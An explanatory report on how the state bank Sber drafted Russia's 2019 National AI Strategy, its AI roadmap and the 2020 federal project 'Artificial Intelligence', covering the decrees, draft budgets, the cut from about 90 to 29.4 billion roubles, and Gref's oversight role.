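# Sber's role in drafting Russia's 2019 National AI Strategy and the federal project "Artificial Intelligence"

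## What did Russia adopt in 2019 and 2020, and what kind of company is Sber?

In 2019 and 2020 the Russian state adopted three documents on artificial intelligence (AI): a national strategy, a technology roadmap and a federal project with its own budget. Sber, the country's largest bank, which the state controls, drafted all three. President Vladimir Putin and the government approved them between August 2019 and August 2020, after changes to Sber's original drafts. The federal project had lost about two-thirds of its planned federal money by the time it passed. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2020), in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, call the arrangement unique because state-owned firms, with Sber in front, led the country's AI planning, rather than the government or private companies.

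### A state bank with a technology business

Sber's formal name is still Sberbank, short for the Russian for "savings bank", but it has used the brand Sber since September 2020. It grew out of the Soviet savings banks and became a joint-stock company in 1991. The state controls the company with 50% of the voting shares plus one, and private and institutional investors hold the rest. The central bank held the state's stake until April 2020, when the finance ministry bought it for the National Wealth Fund, a state reserve fund. The central bank was therefore Sber's controlling shareholder while Sber was drafting the strategy in 2019, and the government held that position when it approved the federal project in August 2020.

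The company had about 281,000 employees in 2019. It held 28.6% of all Russian banking assets in 2015 and about a third by 2022.

German Gref, previously Putin's economy minister, has run Sber since 2007. Petrella and colleagues describe him as a confidant of the president. Russians had long associated the bank with Soviet-style bureaucracy, and many credit Gref's spending on technology with making it more efficient. In 2011 the bank set up SberTech, a software developer that served only the bank and grew to some 11,500 employees. It started a $100 million venture fund in 2016 for start-ups in financial technology, big data and AI. In 2017 it opened Russia's largest data-processing centre at Skolkovo, the state-backed innovation district near Moscow. By Sber's own count, its "big data initiatives" rose from ten in 2016 to 575 within a few years.

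Those are the bank's own measures of activity, and they are little evidence of how good its AI was. Petrella and colleagues found no single application that had transformed the business, only many small improvements that reportedly added up. Still, Sber was using AI on a large scale and planning to sell it well before anyone asked it to write policy.

### How a decree becomes a budget

Russian policy of this kind has three levels. A presidential decree, at the top, sets aims and binds the government. A national programme, below it, groups the spending on one broad subject. The programme consists of federal projects, each of which has a passport, an official document made up mostly of tables that sets out the project's tasks, yearly targets, budget and responsible officials.

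The AI documents stem from a decree that Putin signed in May 2018, which set national goals for the years to 2024. One result of the decree was the Digital Economy programme. The Presidential Council for Strategic Development and National Projects approved the programme's passport on 4 June 2019, according to the *Passport of the National Programme "Digital Economy of the Russian Federation"* (2019). The presidium (a smaller executive group) of the government's commission on digital development approved the passports of the programme's federal projects.

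The Government Commission on Digital Development's 69-page *Passport of the Federal Project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) illustrates the lowest layer. Its first page lists the people responsible for the project: Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko as its overseer, Deputy Economy Minister Oksana Tarasenko as its head, and a department director in her ministry as its administrator. Tables then give a starting value for each indicator and a target for every year from 2021 to 2024. The strategy called for a "significant increase" in Russian scientific output by 2024. The passport set specific targets for this, including a rise in papers at top-ranked AI conferences from 33 in 2019 to 90 in 2024.

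### Three documents that are easy to confuse

The AI roadmap and the federal project "Artificial Intelligence" are separate parts of the Digital Economy programme. The roadmap belongs to another federal project, "Digital Technologies", which covers technologies with uses in many industries, called "cross-cutting" by Russian officials. The Government Commission on Digital Development's *Passport of the Federal Project "Digital Technologies"* (2019) required officials to produce at least nine technology roadmaps by 30 June 2019 and update them every year. Sber was assigned the one for "neurotechnology and artificial intelligence". The federal project "Artificial Intelligence", which is devoted to AI alone, grew out of the National Strategy.

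| | Date of approval | Approving body | Legal weight | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI roadmap | 1 August 2019 | Presidium of the government's digital development commission | Commission minutes; a plan under the "Digital Technologies" project | Technologies to develop, with estimated costs |
| National Strategy | 10 October 2019 | The president, through Decree No. 490 | Presidential decree; the basis for the plans of ministries and state companies | Aims for 2024 and 2030, without sums |
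| Federal project "Artificial Intelligence" | 27 August 2020 | Presidium of the same commission | Commission minutes; tasks for named officials, with money from the yearly federal budget | Tasks, targets and budget for 2021–2024 |

A chart of AI documents in Tarasenko's slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which she presented that October as deputy economy minister, dates the approval of the AI roadmap by the commission's presidium to 1 August. Petrella and colleagues, among others, place the approval in October, but that is when the roadmap was made public. According to pgplaw.ru (2019), a law firm's digest of press reports, the communications ministry published seven roadmaps, including the one for AI, around 14 October, after the presidium had approved them. The roadmap was thus older than the strategy it was supposed to come under.

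Tarasenko's chart contains a second AI roadmap. On 8 July 2019 the government issued an order on an agreement with Sber to develop AI as a "high-technology field", and the chart includes an action plan for that field, also titled "roadmap" and provisionally due at the end of 2019. Below, "AI roadmap" always means the one of 1 August.

### What Putin signed

Decree No. 490 takes up less than a page, and the National Strategy is attached to it. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) is a full English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Putin approved the strategy and gave the government three orders. It had to amend the Digital Economy programme by 15 December 2019, and as part of that write and approve a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence". It also had to report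 to him on progress every year and set aside money for the decree in each draft federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The government missed the December deadline by more than eight months.

The strategy has 59 numbered paragraphs. It defines AI broadly, as "a set of technological solutions that makes it possible to simulate human cognitive functions" and to achieve results on specific tasks at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The set includes software, data-handling services and communications infrastructure, so a good deal of ordinary computing equipment can count as part of AI. The strategy counts five groups of technology as AI: computer vision, natural language processing, speech recognition and synthesis, decision support, and a forward-looking group that extends to artificial general intelligence (a system that can solve many different kinds of problem, as a person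 can). It treats robotics and driverless vehicles only as "related areas". Sber drafted both the strategy and the AI roadmap, which has practically the same five groups as its budget lines.

Anyone carrying out the strategy must follow seven principles. Some also appear in other countries' AI policies, such as the protection of human rights (including the right to work), security, and transparency about how a system reaches its results. Others concern how the state spends and organises, such as close ties between research and industry, and "reasonable thrift", which means that officials should adapt existing measures before inventing new ones.

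The remaining two principles matter most for a strategy drafted by a company. Technological sovereignty means that Russia should be self-sufficient in AI to the necessary degree, in part through "predominant use" of domestic technology. Support for competition means that nobody may restrict competition between Russian organisations working on AI. The two principles are compatible only because the second is limited to domestic competition. Russian developers get preference over foreign ones but are supposed to compete with each other on equal terms. The first principle clearly favoured Sber, as it would any Russian supplier. The second provides a standard, in the strategy's own text, for judging Sber's later position.

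The strategy's six main tasks are to support research, develop software, improve access to data, improve access to hardware, train specialists and inform the public, and build a system of regulation. Nearly all have one aim for 2024 and another for 2030. Most of these aims are too vague to test. For example, the number of people with AI skills was to grow "significantly" by 2024, and Russian universities were to hold leading positions in the world by 2030.

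Hardware is the exception. Russia was to develop microprocessors that matched foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency by 2024, and have them in wide use at home and abroad by 2030. This was never very plausible. A year after the decree, Petrella and colleagues expected Russia to keep relying on American, Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductor equipment, because its electronics industry was small and worked mainly for the military.

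The strategy called for public platforms holding sound, speech, medical, weather, industrial and video surveillance data, with priority access for Russian "public authorities and organizations". In an analysis of 30 October 2019, CSET took this as a sign of a state-led approach that gives the government first access to data, and contrasted it with an American order of the same year that opened government data to private developers. That reading is a little one-sided, because the priority also covers Russian organisations, so companies such as Sber and the search firm Yandex would share it.

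The text takes a permissive tone on regulation. It warns that excessive rules could slow the technology down, and the measures that follow mostly remove obstacles: experimental legal regimes, simpler testing, and wider access to anonymised and in some cases personal data. The measures also include ethical rules for dealings between people and AI.

The government's digital development commission coordinates the work, but the strategy also gives a formal role to an association of businesses and scientific organisations. The government must involve this association when it writes the action plan and when it proposes changes to the strategy every three years. In November 2019, a month after Putin signed the decree, Gref announced the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies working on AI.

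### What the signed text leaves out

Neither the decree nor the strategy contains any sums of money, apart from some figures on the size of the world market. Paragraph 55 lists funding sources without amounts or shares: the federal and other public budgets, state funds outside the budget, development institutions, state corporations, companies with state participation, and private investors. Sber is a company with state participation, so it was drafting a document that relied on contributions from firms like itself. The estimates were in the AI roadmap, and the federal project's passport later included a budget.

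The strategy also lacks numerical targets. It has indicators, such as the number of organisations using AI, but leaves their values to the later action plan. CSET criticised the vague measures, the missing budget and the lack of any means of enforcement, and predicted delays. Within weeks of that prediction, the federal project was delayed.

CSET also objected that readers could not tell who led the coordinating commission or who sat on it. Tarasenko's slides from the same month include a chart of how the government planned to manage AI policy. The chart lists Gref among the commission's leading figures, alongside Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister. It also shows Gref and the economy minister, Maxim Oreshkin, at the head of a subcommission on AI. The head of the company that drafted the policy was therefore also to help oversee it, which readers could not have learned from the strategy.

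Decree No. 490 is a civilian and largely economic document. It includes "national security" among its overall goals but does not mention weapons or the armed forces, although the defence ministry had published its own ten-point AI plan in March 2018.

The signed strategy gives no percentages for Russia's share of the world AI market. Paragraph 12 expresses only the hope that Russian AI will take "a significant share of the global market", and the wording is the same in the Russian original, the President of the Russian Federation's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). Petrella and colleagues nevertheless cite the decree when they write that the strategy outlined a plan to raise Russia's share from 0.2% in 2018 to 1.8% in 2024.

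The figures probably come from a draft, though it is hard to say which, and the 1.8% was not a goal that Putin signed. The draft federal project in Tarasenko's slides has Russian AI sales rising from 2.1 billion roubles in 2018 to 80.1 billion in 2024. At about 64 roubles to the dollar, the rate in early 2020, the 2018 figure is roughly 0.15% of the world market as the strategy estimates it, which is close enough to 0.2%. But the 2024 figure is only about 0.9% of the forecast market, half the supposed target of 1.8%.

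## How did Sber come to draft the strategy?

Putin's first order on a national AI strategy, in January 2019, mentioned Sber, and he received the company's draft that summer. The reason he turned to Sber is less certain, but the best-supported explanation is that the government was assigning each major technology to a company it controlled, and of those companies Sber had shown the most interest in AI.

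### From a military plan to a presidential order

The military was the first part of the state to propose a national plan. In March 2018 the defence ministry held a conference on AI with the education and science ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences, then issued ten proposals. They included a consortium for AI and big data, a state system of AI training, a national AI centre, AI wargames, and a laboratory at Era, the defence ministry's research campus on the Black Sea. Petrella and colleagues note that the plan put government bodies in the lead and lacked detail on partnerships with private firms. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia to develop national AI roadmap in 2019* reports that Deputy Defence Minister Yury Borisov claimed at the conference that AI would help Russia win information wars.

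The ten points had no official force. In *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy*, Samuel Bendett (2019), a researcher on Russia at the American research organisation CNA, called them guiding principles for the participants. His articles from 2019 are among the fullest accounts in English of how the strategy took shape.

The supervisory board of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a government body that promotes new projects, met on 15 January 2019. Putin afterwards approved a list of instructions, which the Kremlin published on 31 January. As Bendett quotes it, one item required the government to develop "approaches" to a national AI strategy "with the participation of Sberbank of Russia and other interested organizations". Sber was the only company named in the instruction. The government had until 25 February to submit proposals.

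Two days after that deadline, on 27 February, Putin ordered the strategy itself, to be ready by 15 June. He set other technology deadlines that day, including high-speed internet for every Russian school by September. Bendett (2019), in *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15*, expected the strategy to draw on the military's ten points. He attributed the new urgency partly to worry that the United States and China were outspending Russian developers.

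### When did Sber get the task?

Petrella and colleagues write that after the February order, officials "again tasked" Sber with preparing a document. They say "again" because the company was already working on the AI roadmap. Bendett (2019), in the September article *Sneak Preview*, writes instead that Putin himself ordered Sber in May to pull together the various ideas in circulation.

The January instruction supports the earlier date because it shows that Sber was involved four months before May. A start in May would also have given Sber only a few weeks to meet the June deadline. Sber most likely began work in the winter, and Putin confirmed or widened its role in May, when he held a meeting on AI. This reconstruction would explain both versions.

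Although Sber wrote the draft, the January instruction made the government responsible for the strategy and Sber a participant. *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a December notice from the Ministry of Economic Development of the Russian Federation, lists the "formulation and approval" of the strategy among the tasks the ministry completed that year.

Sber got the job of drafting the AI roadmap separately from the strategy, through a government competition for organisations to draft the technology roadmaps. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, had announced results by 1 April 2019. Sber's first version of the roadmap appeared in May, so the company was working on the roadmap and the strategy at the same time.

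### The meeting at School 21

On 30 May, Putin discussed the coming strategy at his meeting on AI at School 21, a Moscow training centre for programmers. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) notes that the state and Sber had set up the school together.

Putin asked for much more money for research, retraining for workers, protection of intellectual property, and flexible laws with special regimes for private investors. He offered to talk personally to any company that hesitated to join. He also repeated his best-known line about AI, that whoever gained a monopoly in it would rule the world. *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, a report by the state news agency TASS, adds that he wanted "universal solutions" for any industry and algorithms for narrow tasks, and that he called technological sovereignty essential to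 the economy and defence.

Technological sovereignty and flexible regulation both appear in the signed strategy. Sber's drafters may have been following the president's wishes, but Sber had probably been working on the strategy for months by then, so Putin may equally have been presenting ideas from its draft.

According to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019), Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov expected a separate federal project on AI to cost up to 90 billion roubles ($1.3 billion) over six years, if the government approved it, and promised to have it ready by October. The money would support research on algorithms and mathematical methods, subsidise trial uses of AI, and help "leading companies" build prototypes. Akimov thought the state should share the risk of the trials with private companies. Sber later asked for almost exactly 90 billion roubles of federal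 money in its draft of the project, so Akimov had named the sum before anyone had published a detailed plan for spending it.

### Gref's case for AI

Three days after the meeting, Gref said on the state television channel Rossiya-1 that it was "quite realistic" for Russia to be among the top five nations in AI, though he called first place an "unresolvable task as of yet". TASS's *Russia may rank among top 5 leaders in Artificial Intellect sphere* (2019) reports his reason, which was that Russia was one of only five countries with major digital infrastructure of its own, such as a search engine and social networks that dominated the home market. The others were the United States, China, Japan and South Korea.

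This was a weak basis for a forecast about AI. Yandex and Mail.ru Group, a large internet company, had built those services, and Russia stood much lower on other measures. Petrella and colleagues cite rankings for 1996 to 2017 that put it 33rd for AI publications and 42nd for citations. They also count 193 Russian AI start-ups, against 1,226 in China and 8,161 in the United States. The claim was more useful as an argument for state support, because it made a high rank look attainable. On 7 June Putin told the St Petersburg economic forum that he would soon sign a decree on the strategy, according to TASS's *Russia prepares national strategy in AI, says Putin*. He signed it four months later.

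By August Sber was also in talks about special rules for AI in Moscow. Companies that took part in the planned experiment would get tax advantages, lighter regulation and access to the city's huge stores of data. Possible uses included transport, medical diagnostics, call centres and face recognition. The software industry association RUSSOFT published two accounts within days of each other that differ on who took the initiative. *Moscow city aims to launch experimental platform for AI technologies* (2019) describes Sber as discussing the creation of the scheme with the authorities. *Moscow might emerge as Russia's "hothouse" for AI* (2019), which draws on the newspaper Kommersant, describes federal and city officials as bringing Sber into the discussion. The first account looks like lobbying and the second like consultation, but in both, Sber was helping to shape special rules that it might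 later use. By October the economy ministry had included the idea in its plans. Tarasenko's slides list a law on experimental legal regimes, including one in Moscow, among the results due by 2024.

Gref was close to Putin and clearly wanted state backing for AI, but the idea that he privately persuaded Putin to have Sber draft the strategy remains an inference. His television interview and the Moscow talks came months after the January instruction, so they are evidence only that he promoted a policy his company was already writing.

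### What the July agreement gave each side

The government's order of 8 July 2019 approved an "agreement of intent" with Sber on AI. The agreement made Sber responsible for developing AI by arrangement with the state, a role officials came to call "lead company". Among other state companies, Russian Railways took quantum communications, Rosatom took quantum computing and new materials, and the defence conglomerate Rostec took quantum sensors. Rostec and the telecoms operator Rostelecom shared 5G mobile networks.

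Putin described the bargain at a ceremony on 10 July, where the government and the companies exchanged agreements. He expected "genuine technological, professional and financial leadership" from the firms, according to Interfax's *Putin pledges state support for firms focused on high tech* (2019). In return he offered financial and tax instruments and a comfortable regulatory environment with flexible, experimental rules. He argued that companies account for up to 80% of successful research and development worldwide. Roadmaps would follow, and TASS reported that they would set targets for infrastructure, for sales and for output based on Russian technology.

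Neither side had committed to much at this point. The contracts with the state companies contained no budgets, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Russia Signs Agreements with Russian Entities to Develop Quantum Technologies*, which relays a report by the analysis firm Stratfor. Sber's firmest duty was to write another plan. According to the economy ministry's notice, Sber would prepare a roadmap for AI as a "high-tech field" and the government would approve it. This roadmap, the second in Tarasenko's chart, was to combine the results of the federal project with the measures of Sber and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investor. This gave Sber the right to draft a plan for the state's AI programme as well as its own.

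An "indicative" table in Tarasenko's slides puts the AI spending Sber offered at 120–150 billion roubles up to 2024. More than half, 75–84 billion, was for people and skills, which covered Sber's own staff and their training as well as SberDevices and other companies in its group. The slides class the agreement as private funding and list Sber's internal projects under it. Much of what Sber promised was therefore investment in its own business.

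The ministry was also preparing to open a "center for the fourth industrial revolution" on Sber's platform in 2020. The center's planned work included researching how to regulate robotics and preparing regulatory documents.

The investment fund signed a separate agreement in early September, under which it would work with foreign partners to attract money for Russian AI companies. This made it the second state-backed organisation with a formal role in AI, but Sber was still responsible for preparing the roadmap.

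### What the other companies contributed

Petrella and colleagues, citing a 16 July 2019 article in the business newspaper Vedomosti, write that Yandex, Mail.ru Group and the oil producer Gazprom Neft "reportedly contributed" to the strategy. Tarasenko's slides support this in general terms, describing a group of AI "leaders" who took an active part in writing the strategy and forming the roadmap. Neither source credits any company with a particular passage or proposal.

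All three had reasons to take part. Yandex had launched its voice assistant, Alice, in 2017. That same year it signed an agreement with Gazprom Neft to apply machine learning to the oil business, and Gazprom Neft later used AI to choose how to develop its oilfields. In November 2019, Gref announced the AI Alliance, whose six members included these three companies. TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO* quotes him as saying that the members had "assumed leadership" on AI in Russia. Petrella and colleagues conclude that the strategy belonged to Sber, even though Yandex had helped to draft it.

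### From the summer draft to the signed text

Sber's draft went to Putin that summer, and Russian news outlets soon published parts of it. Work on it continued in September, when the economy ministry was preparing to create a subcommission on AI whose members would help prepare the strategy, according to *Innovative Development of Russia* (2019), a news digest by the National Intellectual Development Foundation. The government created the subcommission only on 23 November, six weeks after Putin had signed the strategy, so it had no part in the text as a formal body.

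Bendett's September article, which draws on the Russian coverage, describes the draft's proposals. At least half of Russian schools would use AI to tailor teaching to each child, and universities would have to offer a free second master's degree in AI data analysis. To keep AI specialists from emigrating, the draft proposed incomes comparable to those in the ten leading countries. It also proposed tax incentives, a national bank of biological data for medical research, and subsidies for prototype chips.

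The draft's numerical goal for schools is not in the signed strategy, which leaves the values of its indicators to a later action plan. Either Sber or the officials who revised its work made this part of the text harder to test. The signed text kept the draft's call for AI processors that would run faster and use less electricity.

The role of business may also have changed. Bendett found the draft "largely mute" on private companies and called the whole effort top-down, but the signed strategy makes support for competition a principle and gives a formal role to an association that includes businesses. If Bendett described the draft accurately, someone strengthened the role of companies between the summer and October. However, he relied on press coverage, which may have omitted those passages.

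Researchers at the Academy of Sciences also complained to reporters that the draft defined artificial intelligence incorrectly, left "data exchange" unclear, and gave imprecise instructions on training teachers.

Bendett thought the draft appeared to follow the ten points of 2018, which emphasised research centres and training. The resemblance is weak evidence that the military shaped Sber's text, because such proposals are common. Bendett had noted in March that the ten points also resembled the American AI strategy. The draft's most distinctive parts, on schools and healthcare, were civilian.

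### Why Sber?

Petrella and colleagues offer several explanations for the choice of Sber, and the evidence for them varies widely. The first is Sber's record in technology, an example that the Kremlin "evidently" hoped other state bodies would follow. The record is well documented, but the Kremlin's reasoning is an inference, as "evidently" suggests. The record also doesn't explain why Sber was chosen over Yandex, which was at least as strong in AI. Yandex's Alice held 77% of the Russian voice assistant market by 2020, and the company's self-driving cars had covered two million miles.

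The two companies differed more clearly in loyalty. The state controlled Sber, and a confidant of the president ran it. Yandex was private and registered in the Netherlands, and Putin had insinuated that Americans who helped to found it were agents of foreign influence. In 2019 members of parliament considered a bill to cap foreign ownership of "key internet resources" at 20%, which would have forced Yandex to restructure or stop operating in Russia. The bill was dropped after Yandex agreed, in November 2019, to create a foundation with two board seats to represent the Kremlin's interests and the power to block large share sales. Putin had signed the strategy by then.

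The Kremlin's distrust of Yandex is therefore well supported, but its effect on the choice of Sber is harder to establish. Petrella and colleagues infer that Yandex's relations with the Kremlin kept it from applying to draft any of the roadmaps, though Yandex may also not have wanted the work. Distrust did not exclude Yandex from the strategy entirely, since it contributed to the draft.

The July agreements suggest that the government may have been reserving the lead for its own companies in every field, not just AI. Sber, Rosatom, Rostec, Rostelecom and Russian Railways were all under state control, and Putin thanked "large companies with state participation" at the ceremony. He only expressed hope that private firms would also benefit from the better rules. If the government was favoring state companies in this way, Yandex would have missed out on AI even with good relations. Distrust may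 still be one reason the government preferred state companies.

Rostec was the obvious rival among the state companies. Its subsidiaries applied to draft roadmaps for 5G, blockchain, quantum technologies, robotics components, the industrial internet and big data, but none applied for AI. Petrella and colleagues conclude that Rostec cared more about other technologies and left AI to Sber. The evidence of the applications is solid, but Rostec's motive is less clear, because it was also putting AI into weapons and one of its subsidiaries had bought 12.5% of the face-recognition company NtechLab in 2018.

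The Kremlin published the instruction that mentioned Sber on 31 January, before the results of the roadmap competition came out around the end of March. Rostec and Yandex may have seen that AI was already going to Sber and put their effort elsewhere. If so, their absence from the AI competition was partly a result of Sber's position and cannot fully explain it.

The remaining explanation is that some technology-minded officials in the Kremlin wanted to stop the military and the security services from dominating AI investment. Petrella and colleagues write only that officials "may have" seen the choice of Sber this way, and they cite no official or document. The strategy's civilian character fits this explanation, but a simpler reason for it is that the work was part of the Digital Economy programme, which was civilian from the start. The defence ministry was a small investor in any case.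 Open-source estimates, which are uncertain because the budget is secret, put its spending on AI research at as little as $12–36 million a year. The federal project that Akimov described in May would have cost more than $200 million a year.

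## What did Sber's plans ask for, and what did the federal project become?

The AI roadmap put the cost of developing AI at about 392 billion roubles over five years, with most of the money coming from companies. Sber wanted about 90 billion from the federal budget for the federal project, but the government approved 29.4 billion in August 2020. The project's passport doesn't name Sber as a recipient of any of it. Sums are in roubles because published dollar figures use exchange rates from different dates.

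### The roadmap's 392 billion

The AI roadmap, published in October 2019, covered 2020 to 2024. According to Petrella and colleagues, its planned funding was 56.8 billion roubles from the state budget and 334.9 billion, almost six times as much, from other sources. Decision support had the largest share, at 35.1%, followed by computer vision at 21.6%, natural language processing and speech technology at 16.2% each, and advanced methods at 10.8%.

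These shares are the same for the public money and the other money, and each is a whole number of thirty-sevenths (13, 8, 6, 6 and 4). Separate cost estimates for five technologies would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Sber's drafters probably set the two totals first and then divided them by a formula, perhaps based on the number of planned projects. The 392 billion is therefore a rough estimate of what the whole effort might cost, and the figures for each technology add little information. Approval of the roadmap did not commit anyone to pay. The government still had to find its part in the yearly budget, and the rest depended on companies.

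In February 2020 the total was smaller, at 244 billion, with 91 billion to come from the federal budget and 152 billion from elsewhere. Sber was ready to provide 112 billion, about half of it for AI in its own business. The federal contribution had risen from 56.8 to 91 billion, which would be strange if this were a downward revision of the AI roadmap, as Petrella and colleagues present it.

The 244 billion more likely belongs to the second roadmap, for AI as a "high-technology field", which was to combine the federal project with the companies' own measures. The sums fit, since the 91 billion is almost exactly what the federal project was due to receive at the time, and Sber's 112 billion is close to the 120–150 billion it had offered under its July agreement. If this is right, the February version covered both the federal project and the companies' own spending, so the drop from 392 to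 244 billion compares two different plans. Adding the 91 billion to the federal project's 90 billion would also count the same money twice.

### From 90 billion to 29 billion

The figure of 90 billion for the federal project dates from May 2019, when Deputy Prime Minister Akimov gave it as an upper limit. Later drafts stayed near it until the summer of 2020.

| Date | Version | Federal budget, bn | Other sources, bn | Total, bn |
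|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Akimov's estimate, over six years | up to 90 | – | – |
| October 2019 | Draft in Tarasenko's slides | – | – | 111 |
| December 2019 | Sber's draft | 90.5 | about 30 | about 120 |
| Early 2020 | Revised draft | 89.7 | 35.3 | 125 |
| 13 August 2020 | Communications ministry's letter | 22.4 | 5.3 | 27.7 |
| 27 August 2020 | Approved passport, 2021–2024 | 29.4 | 6.9 | 36.3 |

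The early 2020 and mid-August figures come from Kommersant's *Artificially Inflated Intelligence* (2020), which quotes a letter from Deputy Communications Minister Maxim Parshin to other agencies.

The August totals look inconsistent because they count different things. The approved passport has 22.5 billion in ordinary project money, nearly the same as the 22.4 billion in Parshin's letter. It also includes 6.91 billion from a separate state programme for the electronics industry, to be spent on hardware, bringing federal money to 29.4 billion. Companies and other outside sources were to add 6.9 billion, for a total of 36.3 billion. ICT.Moscow's *"Artificial Intelligence" federal project was approved* (2020) gives 36.6 billion, which is probably a mistake, since the three parts it lists also add up to 36.3 billion.

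The budget planning of September 2020 produced another figure, 16.5 billion for 2021 to 2023. It probably covers the first three years of the approved plan without the electronics programme, though Petrella and colleagues describe it as a proposal for a further cut. Without that programme, the passport's federal money for those three years comes to 16.6 billion, and the remaining 5.9 billion of the 22.5 billion falls in 2024. The Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles* (2021) supports this explanation, since the yearly sums for six of the seven planned subsidies it lists match the passport.

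The only large cut therefore came between early 2020 and August, when federal funding fell by about two-thirds. Expected funding from companies and other outside sources fell even more steeply, from about 35 billion to 6.9 billion.

### Why the government cut it

Petrella and colleagues attribute the cut to the coronavirus pandemic, and the timing supports them. The draft still had 89.7 billion at the start of 2020. On 3 July, at a meeting with First Deputy Prime Minister Andrei Belousov, the communications ministry was told to set aside about 25 billion for AI from the Digital Economy programme. In September officials proposed taking 92 billion from the whole programme over three years, so AI was not singled out.

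An unnamed source familiar with the budgeting gave Kommersant another explanation, saying the government had not cut the budget but had changed "the approach to forming it". According to the source, the 22.4 billion was only a "central part" for development work, other agencies would pay for the rest from their own digitalisation budgets, and the total might even exceed Sber's forecast. The communications ministry said only that the budget was not final.

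The passport partly supports this. One of its seven tasks is to bring AI into industries and government agencies, and the budget table has dashes instead of sums for that task, with a note that the money would come from the agencies' own programmes. But a presentation by Sber, which Kommersant also saw, gave budget cuts as the reason for reducing the funding of every measure. The agencies had evidently not agreed to pay. ICT.Moscow reports that the health ministry, the agriculture ministry and Rosselkhoznadzor, the veterinary and plant-health inspectorate, refused to approve the project because it included no money for their part. The government both cut the budget and moved some of the costs elsewhere, and no figures support the claim that total spending might grow.

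Disputes between agencies also slowed the project. A source close to the AI working group of ANO Digital Economy, a non-profit that represents business in the Digital Economy programme, called the disputes the main obstacle to approval. In the spring, officials had discussed merging the project with "Digital Technologies".

Nikolai Legkodimov, a technology consultant at KPMG, did not regret the loss of subsidies. He told Kommersant that subsidies could slow AI down, because firms would start developing "technologies for obtaining state funding". He thought the state would do more good by lifting restrictions on using personal data to train AI, provided the data was properly protected.

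### What the passport paid for

The approved project spread its money over six tasks and left the seventh without any.

| Task | Federal money, bn (rounded) | Examples of targets for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13.2 | Grants to 569 small firms; 50 pilot projects |
| Hardware | 6.9 | Three specialised computing systems for AI |
| Research | 5.8 | Six research centres supported every year |
| Education | 2.2 | 4,241 specialists trained in the year |
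| Publicity and community | 1.0 | 115 hackathons (programming contests) |
| Regulation | 0.2 | 111 technical standards |
| Adoption of AI, and data | none | AI or precision tools on 25% of fields or farms; 5,000 driverless vehicles |

The passport's hardware task was much more modest than the strategy's goal of microprocessors to match foreign ones. It called for three niche systems, after market research to find out which ones would sell. Data, a separate task in the strategy, became part of the unfunded work on adoption.

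The indicators also changed. Besides its sales target, the October 2019 draft in Tarasenko's slides had targets for raising yearly patent applications from 245 to 1,000 by 2024 and indexed journal articles from 798 to 3,200. The slides also included plans for a Russian neuromorphic chip (built to imitate the structure of the brain) and a Russian counterpart to Amazon's cloud computing service. The six main indicators in the passport do not include sales or patents. The new ones include papers at top conferences, the share of federal agencies with approved AI measures (from 0 to 100%) and the number of developers that had received state support (from 0 to 1,199).

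The 1,199 in that last indicator is the sum of 569 small firms with grants, 50 pilot projects and 580 projects in an accelerator, a short programme of training and advice for young companies. It measures how much support the project gave, so it would look good as long as officials handed out the money, even if the companies sold nothing.

The training target is built in a similar way. The 4,241 specialists planned for 2024 consist of the 650 Russia was already training each year, 1,591 people with state vouchers for further education, and 2,000 graduates of new master's degrees. The first of those graduates were due in 2024, and until then the whole increase was to come from the vouchers. The passport also had no approved method for calculating any of the six indicators, and it gave no starting value or targets for one of them, the satisfaction of AI specialists with working conditions in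 Russia.

The passport does not mention Sber by name. The closest it comes is a line about a national school olympiad in AI, which officials were to organise with the help of "AI Alliance companies". Sber could also work with the subsidised research centres, which had to find industrial partners. HSE's *R&D Day with Sber* describes an event where scientists from AI centres at four institutions presented research useful to the bank's business.

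The sums were not very large for Sber. It invested about 30 billion in AI in 2020 alone, according to figures from Sber executive Alexander Vedyakhin reported by ICT.Moscow. That was as much as the federal project was to receive from the federal budget over four years.

### Who ran it

The economy ministry was in charge. It wrote the rules for most of the subsidies, and other ministries needed its agreement for many of their reports. For example, the industry ministry needed it for reports on hardware, and the science ministry for reports on publications and university places.

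Sber's influence came through the AI subcommittee of the government's digital development commission. Gref co-chaired it with the economy minister, who was Maxim Oreshkin until January 2020 and then Maxim Reshetnikov. The Ministry of Economic Development assigned the subcommittee to consider proposals on AI, coordinate the federal project and help carry out the high-technology roadmap. The subcommittee was also responsible for implementing the government's agreements with Sber and the investment fund, so Gref helped oversee his own company's agreement with the state.

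The AI Alliance brought in other companies. Tarasenko's slides from October 2019 proposed a consortium with a permanent core of companies, a wider group of AI leaders and a circle of advisers. Gref announced the alliance a month later, with Sber, Yandex, Mail.ru Group, the mobile operator MTS, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund as members. They were to develop AI products with the state, under the economy ministry's supervision, according to bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019). The investment fund would arrange the financing and promote the results abroad.

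A year later, Petrella and colleagues found little visible cooperation among the members. They credit the alliance with one success, lobbying for "regulatory sandboxes", the experimental legal regimes that became available in January 2021. The sandboxes benefited the companies, but lobbying for them required agreement only on what to ask of the government. Building products together would have been harder, since several members were competitors.

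Smaller firms, universities and scientists had another way to give input, through ANO Digital Economy's working group on AI. The group began by providing expert advice for the federal project and was still meeting in December 2024 (ANO Digital Economy, 2024).

### Where the money went and what came of it

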